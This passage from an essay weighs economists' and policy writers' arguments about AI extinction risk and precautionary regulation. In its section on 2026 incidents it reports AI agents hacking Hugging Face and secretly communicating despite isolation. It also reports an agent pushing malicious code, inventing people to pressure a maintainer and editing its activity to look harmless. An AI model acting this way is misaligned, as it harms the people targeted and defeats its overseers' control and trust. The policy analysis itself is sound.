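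In an AI version, companies and governments might hand more and more decisions to AI systems over 20 years. Each step works well, and at first people could undo any of them. By the twelfth year, nobody can run the banks, power grids or armies without the systems, and in the twentieth, the systems' goals turn out to conflict with human survival. The last chance to prevent the harm comes in the eleventh year, nine years before it occurs.

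In both cases people should count the time left to act rather than the time left before the harm, because what they learn by waiting is useful only if they learn it before the point of no return. If Thierer's condition meant that the chance to prevent a danger will soon end, it would classify the asteroid correctly. It might also cover superintelligence, at least for someone who expects it within a few years and doubts that anyone could switch it off afterwards.

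The best defence of Thierer's stricter condition, that a harm be immediate, is that people predict distant dangers badly. He writes that "knowledge and resource constraints" severely limit anyone's ability to foresee the course of technology, and Russell's forecast is an example. Ignoring distant harms therefore avoids many false alarms. But this defence treats immediacy as a proxy for good evidence, and the proxy fails when there is good evidence of a distant danger. The conditions that a harm be tangible and highly probable already deal with weak evidence.

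*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes that policymakers can separate out "speculative" risks and give them low priority. The dispute also bears on Thierer's test, which depends largely on whether "tangible" means that a harm has already happened or that people have sound reasons to expect it.

### The technopanic paper

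A year after his study, Thierer again argued that the threats from AI were being inflated, this time with the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that extreme rhetoric about AI has crowded out sober debate and pushed politicians towards harmful rules. They grant that "algorithmic systems can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI argue reasonably. They also say that calling the reaction a panic does not mean that the technology is harmless.

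As evidence, they quote alarming articles and interviews, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand in Time magazine that governments shut down all large training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and an article in which Mowshowitz warned that people could "starve, boil or freeze". They also cite Buterin's donation of $665.8 million to the Future of Life Institute, and a Guardian editor's public remark that a piece on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as one on its best cases. They count legislation too. American states had introduced more than 90 bills on AI by the middle of 2023, and by April 2024 there were nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress.

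Weiss-Blatt and colleagues chose the quotations as striking examples, so the quotations show that some people wrote extreme things but not how common such writing was. The bill counts do not measure fear of extinction either, because lawmakers had many other concerns. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues themselves describe politicians acting on "risks more mundane" than superintelligence, such as Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT over privacy.

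Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories of the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and found that most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. One of them, Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". This is a good reason not to count the letter's signatures as support for the extinction scenario. But the interviews did not cover the later one-sentence statement, whose signers endorsed a claim about extinction and little else.

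The paper also suggests that AI companies may talk about doom because it makes their products sound powerful, and that nonprofits that study doom depend on donors who fear it. One such donor, Open Philanthropy, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on preparing people to work against "rogue AI". These incentives are a reason to check the claims, but they don't show that the claims are false, and companies that want to avoid regulation have an equally strong incentive to play the danger down. Some of the passages that the paper lists as extreme rhetoric are arguments. Quoting Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as an example of panic does not answer his argument that competition would favour AI systems that protect themselves and gain power at people's expense.

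Thierer's own language had not always been careful. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky suggested airstrikes on data centres "potentially even with nuclear weapons". In the passage that Thierer and his co-authors quoted a year later, Yudkowsky wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. That proposal is alarming, but it does not call for nuclear strikes on data centres.

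Thierer also drew opposite lessons from the nuclear age in the two works. In 2023 he argued that if governments struggle to control physical weapons and materials, they will hardly find algorithms easier to control. In 2024 he and his co-authors argued that since people have so far managed the risks of weapons of mass destruction, they are much more likely to manage those of AI, which is not a weapon. He could reconcile the two arguments by saying that voluntary management works where formal control fails. But in 2023 he had also admitted that nobody knows how much of the nuclear success was due to diplomacy and how much to the great cost of building a bomb, and he added that cost would not restrain the spread of code. If cost was the main reason, the nuclear record is little reason to feel reassured about AI.

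### What he has said in 2026

Thierer's statements in 2026 mostly attack particular bills. In March, Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) quoted him on a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to freeze data centre construction. He called it a "declaration of war on computation in America" that would give China the lead. His July article for the R Street Institute, *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn't*, treats forecasts of mass unemployment as another false alarm but has no bearing on extinction.

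In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that came much closer to the question. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman responded within days in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. They objected to prison sentences of up to 20 years, a pause with no fixed end and a cabinet-level department to control the technology, and warned of damage to innovation, national security and free speech.

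All of these objections concern the remedy, and someone who believes that superintelligence might well kill everyone could still make them all. They therefore do not indicate that Thierer has reapplied his test to superintelligence or moved it into his exception.

Thierer could apply his demand for precise terms to Sanders and Casar's bill, which defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include many systems that endanger nobody. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", a catastrophe that might be irreversible. A critic using Thierer's test could reject the first definition and still take the second seriously.

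The economy has also changed since Thierer contrasted trackable weapons with elusive code. To show what a pause would put at risk, the September R Street Institute essay cites a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, one of the largest private investments since the railways. But data centres on that scale are tangible and easy to track. Thierer can still answer that a finished model is only a file, which anyone can copy. If so, regulators would have their best opportunity to act before training ends, while the system still depends on a building they can find.

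## James Broughel and Bronwyn Howell: the danger must be demonstrated first

James Broughel, an American economist who studies regulation, accepts strong precautions against a catastrophe once somebody has shown that it is likely. He would make this exception for AI extinction risk, but in 2023 he thought nobody had shown that extinction was likely. Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation at Victoria University of Wellington, doubts that anyone can know the harms of today's AI in advance. She wants rules for particular uses of AI and barely mentions extinction.

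### What Broughel's exception covers

Broughel wrote *Rules for Robots* in 2023 for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He agrees with Sunstein that the precautionary principle is incoherent, and also uses the example of golden rice. But he writes that the most stringent oversight can make sense when risks are "fairly likely to occur and also devastating and irreversible".

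Unlike Thierer's test, Broughel's does not require a danger to be immediate, so it could cover a catastrophe decades away. Its probability requirement is stricter, though Broughel never gives a number for "fairly likely".

He thinks, for example, that the law may reasonably restrict access to AI software that would probably give people easy ways to produce dangerous pathogens. A well-founded forecast of what people could do with the software is enough for him, even if no one has yet used it to make a pathogen.

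Such restrictions may be hard to maintain once people can download a model. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, assessed the safeguard of removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models. It found that this works but may not last, because further training might restore what the developers had left out.

Broughel sets a separate standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. He thinks AGI should be treated as an existential risk only after someone has demonstrated that it could do widespread and irreversible harm, and that such harm is "relatively likely under certain conditions".

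Those last three words could make the standard much easier to meet. Extinction may be unlikely overall but likely if a company builds a superintelligence it cannot control, and a government might then restrict only that project. Broughel does not develop this point, and in his conclusion he wants "doomsayers" to show also that regulation is better than resilience and that its costs are justified. This reverses the Wingspread Declaration by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes to regulate.

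### Three questions from the Kyoto debate

Broughel takes his method from Fred Smith, the founder of the Competitive Enterprise Institute. In 1997 Smith wrote about whether America should join the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, and sorted the dispute into scientific, economic and political questions. Broughel asks the same kinds of question about AGI:

- Scientific: can anyone build AGI and, if so, when?
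- Economic: would the risk be existential, moderate or benign?
- Political: can policy solve the problem, and at what cost?

The answers are supposed to help a government choose between prevention, which relies on regulation, and resilience, which Broughel associates with markets. He argues that prevention tends to make society poorer, while resilience makes it richer and so better able to deal with many other dangers. Even so, he would consider bans, strict licensing or audits if the risk were existential. His table combines the possible answers into eight scenarios:

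| Can anyone build AGI? | Nature of the risk | Can policy achieve the desired outcome? | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | Yes, at high cost | Prevention or resilience |
| Yes | Existential | Yes, at low cost | Prevention or resilience |
| Yes | Moderate | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Moderate | Yes, at high cost | Prevention or resilience |
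| Yes | Moderate | Yes, at low cost | Prevention or resilience |
| Yes | Benign | Yes, for free | Resilience |

Resilience wins outright in four scenarios and prevention in none. Broughel concludes that resilience should be the default.

That does not follow, because the count depends on how he drew up the rows, and he could have drawn them differently without any new fact about AI. If Broughel had divided "high cost" into "high" and "very high" for both existential and moderate risks, the table would have ten rows and resilience would still win only four. If he had divided the first row into "never" and "not this century", resilience would win five out of nine. Sunstein made the same objection to treating unknown possibilities as equally likely.

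The four wins are also ones that even a firm believer in precaution could accept. In two of them, AGI is either impossible or harmless, so there is nothing to prevent. In the other two, policy cannot achieve its aim. Where the danger is real and policy can work, Broughel's answer is "prevention or resilience", so the table gives no guidance in the cases people argue about.

It is especially odd that prevention does not win when the risk is existential and policy can remove it cheaply. Broughel's reason is that prevention can backfire. He concedes that society may have only one chance to respond well to an existential risk, but argues that a pause might hold back well-intentioned companies and give the lead to rogue states, terrorists or hackers. This is his best argument, because it should worry even someone who cares only about survival.

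But a policy that backfires does not achieve the desired outcome at low cost, so it belongs in a different row. Broughel also describes some of these malicious groups as trying to steal advanced AI, but they would have less to steal if the leading companies had not built it. A rival state that can develop its own AI is a harder problem for anyone who favours a pause.

Counting rows also ignores how likely and how severe each scenario is. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to the rows in which AGI is impossible or benign, and a 10% chance to an extinction that policy could prevent for $1 trillion. Resilience then has a 90% chance of being the right strategy. But prevention is still the better default if we use Posner's figure of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction, because it costs $1 trillion and avoids an expected loss of $60 trillion.

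Broughel ends his discussion of the table by noting that America never joined the Kyoto Protocol but roughly met its target anyway. This is a fair warning against assuming that only a treaty can solve a problem. But the analogy is less helpful to his case in two other ways. He acknowledges that scientists now tend to agree that the planet is warming, so the people who raised the alarm in the 1990s, when the question was still open, turned out to be right. And a country that acts too late on emissions can still make deeper cuts afterwards.

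### Pascal's mugging and the demand for proof

Broughel would distrust the $60 trillion figure. He thinks cost-benefit analysis invites Pascal's mugging when the loss is extinction, and he fears that society could be "bankrupted while chasing phantom risks". In a footnote, he cites Jones's first paper as one sign that research on AI regulation has started badly.

Broughel would replace the calculation with a demand for empirical proof that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He expects most muggings to fail this test, but accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to devote significant resources to a danger that passes it.

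Pascal's mugging is a good objection to acting on tiny probabilities, but the median estimates in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites were 5% and 10%. A 5% chance of extinction is much too large for that objection to apply, though it may still be too small to count as "fairly likely". Broughel gives no separate argument for holding back in that middle range. He could reasonably object that the researchers are only guessing, but that is a complaint about their evidence and is unrelated to Pascal's mugging.

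Cost-benefit analysis leads to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of extinction justifies unlimited spending, only when an analyst puts an unlimited value on survival. Using Posner's estimate of the cost of extinction, removing a one in a billion chance of it is worth only $600,000. In Jones's calculation, once the units are made consistent, the optimal spending at a 1% risk is zero.

Broughel suggests two other methods. Risk-risk analysis compares the dangers a policy removes with those it creates, such as the deaths that may follow when a regulation raises energy prices. Cost-effectiveness analysis identifies the cheapest way to reach an agreed goal, and Broughel thinks this can make sense when the goal is to avoid a disaster.

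Officials who used cost-effectiveness analysis would still need probabilities. Suppose a licensing law costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, while a research programme costs $2 billion and lowers it by 0.05 points. Research is more cost-effective, at $4 billion for each tenth of a point. But both reductions are the kind of guess Broughel wanted to avoid, and a government could not use the comparison to decide how much to spend in total.

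Nobody can observe an extinction and then regulate, so the proof Broughel demands can only come from testing the steps that might lead to one, such as whether AI systems evade controls and whether their operators can stop them. Broughel already reasons this way about pathogens. He also dismissed the 2023 pause letter partly because its drafters assumed that more computing power means more danger, for which he saw little evidence. Researchers can investigate that assumption, so his standard is not impossible to meet. But he does not say which findings would be enough, so a sceptic can ask for more after each new result.

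### The early signs of 2026

For most AI risks, Broughel prefers to deal with problems as they emerge. He admits that this may not work for existential risks, but adds that "presumably there will be early signs of problems" before an AI apocalypse. He also expects credible risks to become easier to tell from imaginary ones as AGI gets closer. Two incidents in July 2026 tested those expectations.

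In one, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members and a contractor from the independent evaluator METR then spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident, according to METR's report, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language account from an Argentine university, gives METR's figures. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

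The other incident took place at AISI, where staff ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

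These incidents support several claims that a sceptic could have called speculation in 2023. Agents exceeded their limits, cooperated with one another and deceived people, although nobody had told them to. In AISI's case the agent was only trying to finish its task, which fits the idea of instrumental convergence.

Broughel also wants evidence that a problem is systemic, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *‘Rules for Robots’ report offers framework for AI regulation* adds that the problem must not be going away by itself. The evidence on this point is fairly strong, since METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

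The incidents do not show that any agent wanted to hurt people, could have survived a determined attempt to switch it off, or had a means of killing everyone. AISI's staff contained their incident within about an hour of discovering it. They had also created unusual conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed by permitted means. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

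The less likely the incidents would have been if AI were going to stay under control, the more they should raise anyone's estimate of extinction risk. Suppose someone had put the chance of an eventual fatal loss of control at 5%, and thinks incidents like these were 90% likely if that disaster is coming and 45% likely if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, his estimate should rise to about 9.5%, which is nearly double but still not "fairly likely" in any ordinary sense. Someone who thinks the incidents were equally likely either way should not change his estimate.

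Broughel was right that signs would appear before a catastrophe. But waiting is safe only if people notice the signs, disclose them and respond in time.

AISI noticed its incident late, through general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the agents as they worked. Its staff had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and say they did not reconsider quickly enough. They have since tightened access and started to introduce live monitoring, the kind of learning advocates of resilience expect. But a more capable agent might have got through, since AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

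Disclosure has been worse. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two earlier incidents that became public only later, one in May involving the software repository RubyGems and one in June in which an Australian government health portal was breached. OpenAI did not report the first, and it has not said whether it reported the second to the European Union's AI Office. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the law requires. A government waiting for early signs of danger cannot act on incidents that companies don't disclose.

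### Howell's case for rules that follow uses

Howell, also a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, has a different complaint, that precaution assumes knowledge regulators do not have. In AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), she recalls the laws that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of early motor cars. Regulators knew about runaway horses, so they applied a remedy for horses to a machine that a trained driver could control much better. The rule delayed the benefits of faster travel, and pedestrians who relied on the flag did not learn how to behave around fast cars.

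She believes that governments are repeating the mistake with AI. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that regulators designed their methods for older systems that analyse large data sets, and that these methods do not suit generative models such as ChatGPT. *Regulating AI*, an interview (Pethokoukis and Howell 2024), compares such models with medicines. Researchers who test a drug know who will take it and have a rough idea of what harm to look for. The developer of a general model often lacks this knowledge, because other people will adapt the model and find uses its makers never considered.

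HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes Howell as writing that, under uncertainty, people cannot adequately define or quantify either the probability of harm or its occurrence. This goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, because people don't even know the possible outcomes.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, therefore recommends rules for specific uses, together with insurance or similar arrangements to deal with harm after it happens. She accepts that "some harm is inevitable as society learns". In the interview she advised governments to gather more information and keep their tools ready, because "we've got time". She also cited a count of 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with the daily use of these systems. That count depends on people reporting what goes wrong, so the late disclosures of 2026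 make it less reassuring.

Howell does not assess extinction risk in these sources. The summary of her October 2024 paper lists "threats to human survival" among the fears that AI has provoked, before turning to how governments manage risk. The interview does not cover extinction. She states no exception for catastrophes, so the closest verdict is "no exception used", but that describes her general approach to AI regulation and does not mean she found the risk of extinction to be small.

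Howell's remedies would not cover extinction. An insurer with $100 billion cannot pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate. Waiting also makes sense only if the tools governments keep ready will still work when they need them.

Howell's own example gives a reason to doubt this. She ends her account of the red flag by saying that the "existential risk" of cars turned out to be the carbon emissions from their fuel. Early regulators could not have been expected to predict that, which supports her view of foresight. But people recognised the danger only after they had built whole economies around the car, when correcting the problem had become very expensive.

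Sunstein starts from similar ignorance about what will happen but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, favouring strong measures. That ignorance alone doesn't justify either policy. Howell's advice is sensible for harms that society can repair, while Sunstein's applies to irreparable ones.

The incidents of 2026 also expose a gap in rules that regulate how AI is used. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the agents caused trouble during research and testing, before their developers had released the models. A rule about AI in hospitals or banks would not have applied. Howell had also argued that companies have no interest in releasing a harmful product, but that incentive does little to protect outsiders from a model that is still being tested.

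She could reply that security testing is a use and should have its own rule. That would be consistent, though it would bring her close to the regulation of development that MacCarthy and Beier want. AISI's mistake also fits her diagnosis well, because its staff relied on assumptions from earlier models and did not foresee that an agent would use its internet access against real people.

Neither Broughel nor Howell seems to have said publicly whether these events change their views on extinction. Their arguments are also hard to reconcile. Broughel wants advocates of regulation to demonstrate a danger before the government acts. If Howell is right that nobody can define the harms of generative AI in advance, advocates could not meet Broughel's standard until the harm had happened, and his exception would never apply to extinction. Broughel can avoid that result only by accepting evidence about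 what AI systems are able and inclined to do, as he does for software that would help people make pathogens.

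## Tyler Cowen: no forecast of doom deserves much weight, and standing still is not an option

Howell doubts that anyone can know the harms of today's AI in advance. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, extends that doubt to everything AI may do in the long run, including killing everyone. He concludes that no forecast of doom deserves much weight and that America should go ahead with AI. He does not appeal to any special class of catastrophes, so his verdict is "no exception used".

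### The essay of March 2023

On 27 March 2023, five days after the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, Cowen (2023) published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He begins by observing that most living Americans have known only an unusually calm period, in which their country dominated much of the world and no technology radically changed life. He expects AI to end the technological calm and thinks events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance.

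Cowen's central premise is that nobody can predict what a radical technology will do beyond the short term. The printing press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also the Wars of Religion and the spread of writings by Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea of this, and Cowen thinks the same was true of fire and fossil fuels. He also thinks people who knew the whole story would still choose to have the printing press.

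Cowen concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He therefore treats extinction as "a distant possibility, just like every other future". He declines to argue with pessimists on their own terms because he thinks long arguments about the future give people the illusion that they can predict it. He thinks such arguments also make people gloomier, since it is much easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how it might hold together.

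He then imagines someone asking if he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground is impossible, because the calm period is ending anyway and "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". If upheaval is coming with or without AI, he argues, people should at least get something in return. He thinks AI offers cheap intelligence, help with other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. If America waited, he writes, it would face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem (making AI pursue the goals people intend). He sees no prospect of international cooperation and concludes that "we should take the plunge".

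Cowen nevertheless supports alignment research, as he would support work to improve any other technology, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He objects to sacrificing progress or liberty for safety. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk.

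### Many unlikely stories can make a likely outcome

Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander recalled that people had similarly assumed AI was far off because nobody knew when it would arrive, and that progress then came faster than most of them expected.

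Cowen infers that extinction is unlikely because every specific scenario is unlikely, and this inference is weak. Suppose someone writes 1,000 detailed, mutually exclusive stories about AI and gives each a 0.1% chance of coming true. If everyone dies in 300 of them, the chance of extinction is 30%, although no single story is likely. Cowen would need a reason to think that only a few of the stories end in extinction, and he can't get one from agnosticism.

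Alexander tried three ways to repair the argument, using the example of an alien starship 100 miles long that is approaching Earth:

- Things that kill all of humanity are extremely rare, so people should assume that this one will not. But nobody has met such a ship before, so there is no record to consult. Someone could say that none of about a hundred major inventions has killed everyone. Someone else could answer that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors.
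- The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders or dead, and killing everyone is only one possibility out of a hundred. But the possibilities are not equally likely, and anyone could lower the apparent danger by inventing more harmless ones.
- Nobody has proved that the ship is dangerous, so the chance is zero. Alexander thinks some experts made this mistake early in the Covid pandemic, when they treated a lack of studies on human transmission as evidence that it did not happen.

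Alexander's alternative is that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Sunstein's objection to treating unknown possibilities as equally likely applies to that rule too. Alexander reached his own estimate of the risk, 33%, by thinking about the particular case.

He also complained that "distant possibility" might mean 33%, 5% or 1%. Cowen has not since become much more exact. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as telling the magazine The Point, "I've never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world," which is consistent with putting the chance at 10%.

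Mowshowitz, who agrees with Cowen about most other technologies, also attacked the premise about prediction. He granted that nobody could have foreseen the details of what fire would bring, but argued that an observer might well have predicted that humans would use it to dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals need. He thinks the forecast that a more capable intelligence will take control from a less capable one is equally broad, so it doesn't depend on one elaborate scenario.

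This is a good answer to Cowen's examples. Someone who cannot foresee the Reformation may still be able to say whether printing presses could kill everybody. But Mowshowitz also argued that true agnosticism should make people pessimistic, because most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, contain little that humans value. This is another count of possibilities that ignores their probabilities. Companies train an AI on human writing and try to shape its behaviour, so they are not picking at random from all possible minds. The dispute is about whether they succeed in shaping it.

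Cowen's warning about long arguments is the part of his agnosticism that survives. Noah Smith, for example, got his 10% estimate by pressing AI models to raise a much lower figure. A person who has spent years imagining disasters may have raised his own estimate in a similar way. The sensible response is to discount that estimate rather than ignore it. If the habit has inflated Alexander's 33% tenfold, the discounted estimate is 3.3%, still above the threshold of about 2.4% for spending on safety in the corrected version of Jones's model.

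*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Most of the researchers were academics with no company affiliation, which counters the suspicion that the fear is marketing. Surveys still don't answer Cowen's objection, because he thinks experts cannot foresee such outcomes either.

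Cowen does not apply that standard to every forecast. According to Fortune (2026), he declared at a conference in May 2026 that "AI will not bring mass unemployment" but would change most jobs. Economists have evidence about labour markets that nobody has about superintelligence, so he may be entitled to more confidence about jobs. But once he accepts that some questions about AI's future can be answered better than others, he has to examine the arguments for extinction risk before dismissing the question as unanswerable.

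### If stability is ending anyway

Cowen's claim that the calm is over does not depend on his agnosticism, because someone who could predict AI perfectly might still expect America to lose its dominance. Mowshowitz agreed that things could not stay the same forever, but he doubted that the end of American dominance would put him in physical danger.

Noah Smith praised the essay in a Twitter post the day after it appeared, listed by the link-sharing site upcarta, but objected that people had already been living with radical technological change for over a decade. If Smith is right, the years before AI were less calm than the essay suggests, and AI's arrival is less of a break with the past.

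The technological half of the claim is also partly circular. The calm is ending mainly because companies are building AI, so its end can be treated as fixed only if nobody can stop them. Cowen believes nobody can. In an August 2026 column for The Free Press, he answered "Not much" to a friend who asked what could stop or significantly slow AI. He thinks AI would continue even if some AI companies went bankrupt, just as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. That is a reasonable forecast about a financial crash, but it is much weaker evidence about what governments could do if they agreed to limit the computing power available for training.

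Even if Cowen is right that no stable option exists, that alone does not show that people should go ahead, because one unstable future can be far more dangerous than another. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% if the world builds superintelligence quickly and 2% if it delays. Both futures are turbulent, but the first is five times as likely to end in extinction. Cowen can treat the two as equal only by remaining agnostic and refusing to estimate either risk.

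Sunstein and Cowen both start from unknown probabilities. Sunstein thinks this uncertainty can make strong protective measures reasonable, while Cowen treats it as a reason to give the danger little weight and proceed.

Mowshowitz answered the question about the plane differently. He would refuse to board one that had only a 90% chance of landing safely, and if someone told him that everybody must fly eventually, he would work on air safety first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI who also replied to Cowen in 2023, made a similar proposal. He compared the dispute to the early pandemic, when one loud camp wanted permanent lockdown and another wanted no restrictions, while a few people worked on vaccines. He wanted a programme of alignment research as urgent as the vaccine effort, with independent monitoring of AI companies in the meantime.

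Cowen could accept nearly all of that, since he funds alignment research. They would disagree about what to do if the AI is finished before the research is.

### China, and a government with the strongest AI

Cowen's best reason not to wait is his premise about China. If an authoritarian rival will build the same technology a year later, a pause may leave the risk of extinction unchanged and add a risk of tyranny. Mowshowitz accepted that the choice might be this bad, but he wanted people who went ahead for that reason to say openly that they were accepting a large risk, instead of treating the risk as undefined and therefore close to zero.

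Alexander tested the premise in Astral Codex Ten in December 2025. He thinks it matters a great deal that the free world gets advanced AI first, but he concluded that safety rules would affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain", meaning that they might help America as easily as hurt it. That conclusion applies to the kinds of rules governments were considering, such as testing and disclosure. A pause of several years would shrink the lead much more.

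Cowen returned to the subject in March 2026 in his column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*. The Free Press's summary line said it is tempting for the government to put brakes on AI and added, "Unfortunately, our enemies won't." According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he also argued against nationalising the industry because private companies built the strongest models, even in China, and governments have a poor record with advanced software.

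The end of that column complicates his 2023 argument, in which a longer period of American dominance was one of the main benefits of going ahead. He still wants America to win, but he now thinks the biggest risk is that "the government with the most powerful AI systems becomes the bad guy itself", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026). He means the American government, and gives the Vietnam War as an example of what it can do. He does not explain how agnosticism allows him to rank this risk above the others.

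He has also come to accept a limited role for the state. In a Marginal Revolution post that month (2026), he wrote that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts any administration. But he expects a federal government with no say to "lunge and take over the whole thing", so he wants lasting forms of interference that give officials some, but not too much, control and are "actually somewhat useful from a safety perspective".

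Cowen opposed the government's intervention in June. It had ordered Anthropic to withhold its Fable 5 model from everyone who was not an American citizen, because it believed users had partly bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic disputed this but took the model down because it had no other practical way to comply. Cowen wrote that such a move could cripple AI progress around the world, and disclosed in the same column that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. That connection is a reason to read his defence of the company with care, but it hardly explains his view of extinction, which he published years earlier and which some of Anthropic's staff reject.

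After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Cowen called for "a coordinated national and, indeed, international effort" to limit such episodes, in a column he excerpted on Marginal Revolution at the start of September. He warned that the effort would be expensive and that no amount of spending would solve the problem completely. In 2023 he had said that no options for international cooperation were on the table. He has therefore dropped one of the premises behind "take the plunge", at least for AI systems that escape control, though he still does not favour a halt.

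### Why believers in doom do not bet on it

In 2023, Cowen also began to argue in his Bloomberg columns that people who really expect AI to destroy the world should bet against the markets, and that hardly any of them do. He later listed ten excuses that he hears from them and considers inadequate, including that nobody could collect the winnings, that nobody knows the date, and that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia have been a better investment.

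The first excuse is better than Cowen allows. Suppose a contract costs $6 and pays $100 if the stock market collapses. A worrier thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and he ignores other causes of a collapse. If investors always panicked early enough for him to collect and spend the money, the contract would be worth $10 to him and he should buy it. If half of the possible extinctions would come without warning, the contract is worth only $5 to him, which is less than its price. His belief is the same in both cases, so his refusal to bet does not show that he is insincere.

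Even a payment that arrives in time may be worth little, because someone who wins $100 one month before the end has only that month to enjoy it. Someone worried about extinction could instead take out a 30-year loan and spend the money now, but if he puts the risk at 10%, he will most likely have to repay the whole loan.

Cowen's argument does apply to slower disasters. If AI first causes blackouts, bank failures or a war, share prices should fall while people are still alive to profit. Anyone who thinks that path is likely ought to hold some protection against it. But most options expire within a few years, so someone who expects trouble at some point between 2030 and 2046 would have to keep buying new ones, which is expensive. They might reasonably spend the money on safety research instead.

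### What interest rates can and cannot show

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a more careful market test using real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. In the standard economic model, the real rate is the sum of people's impatience, the yearly chance of extinction, and economic growth multiplied by the curvature of utility. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die. When they save less, lenders must offer less credit or charge more for it, so the real rate rises.

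With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and a curvature of 1, the real interest rate is 3%. AI that raised growth to 10% would raise the rate to 11%, while AI that left growth unchanged but brought a 5% annual chance of extinction would raise it to 8%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that actual long-term rates were too low to fit either case. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong and people could profit by betting that rates would rise.

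That bet partly avoids the problem of collecting after extinction. The worrier profits if other investors become worried while there is still time, because long-term bonds will then fall in price.

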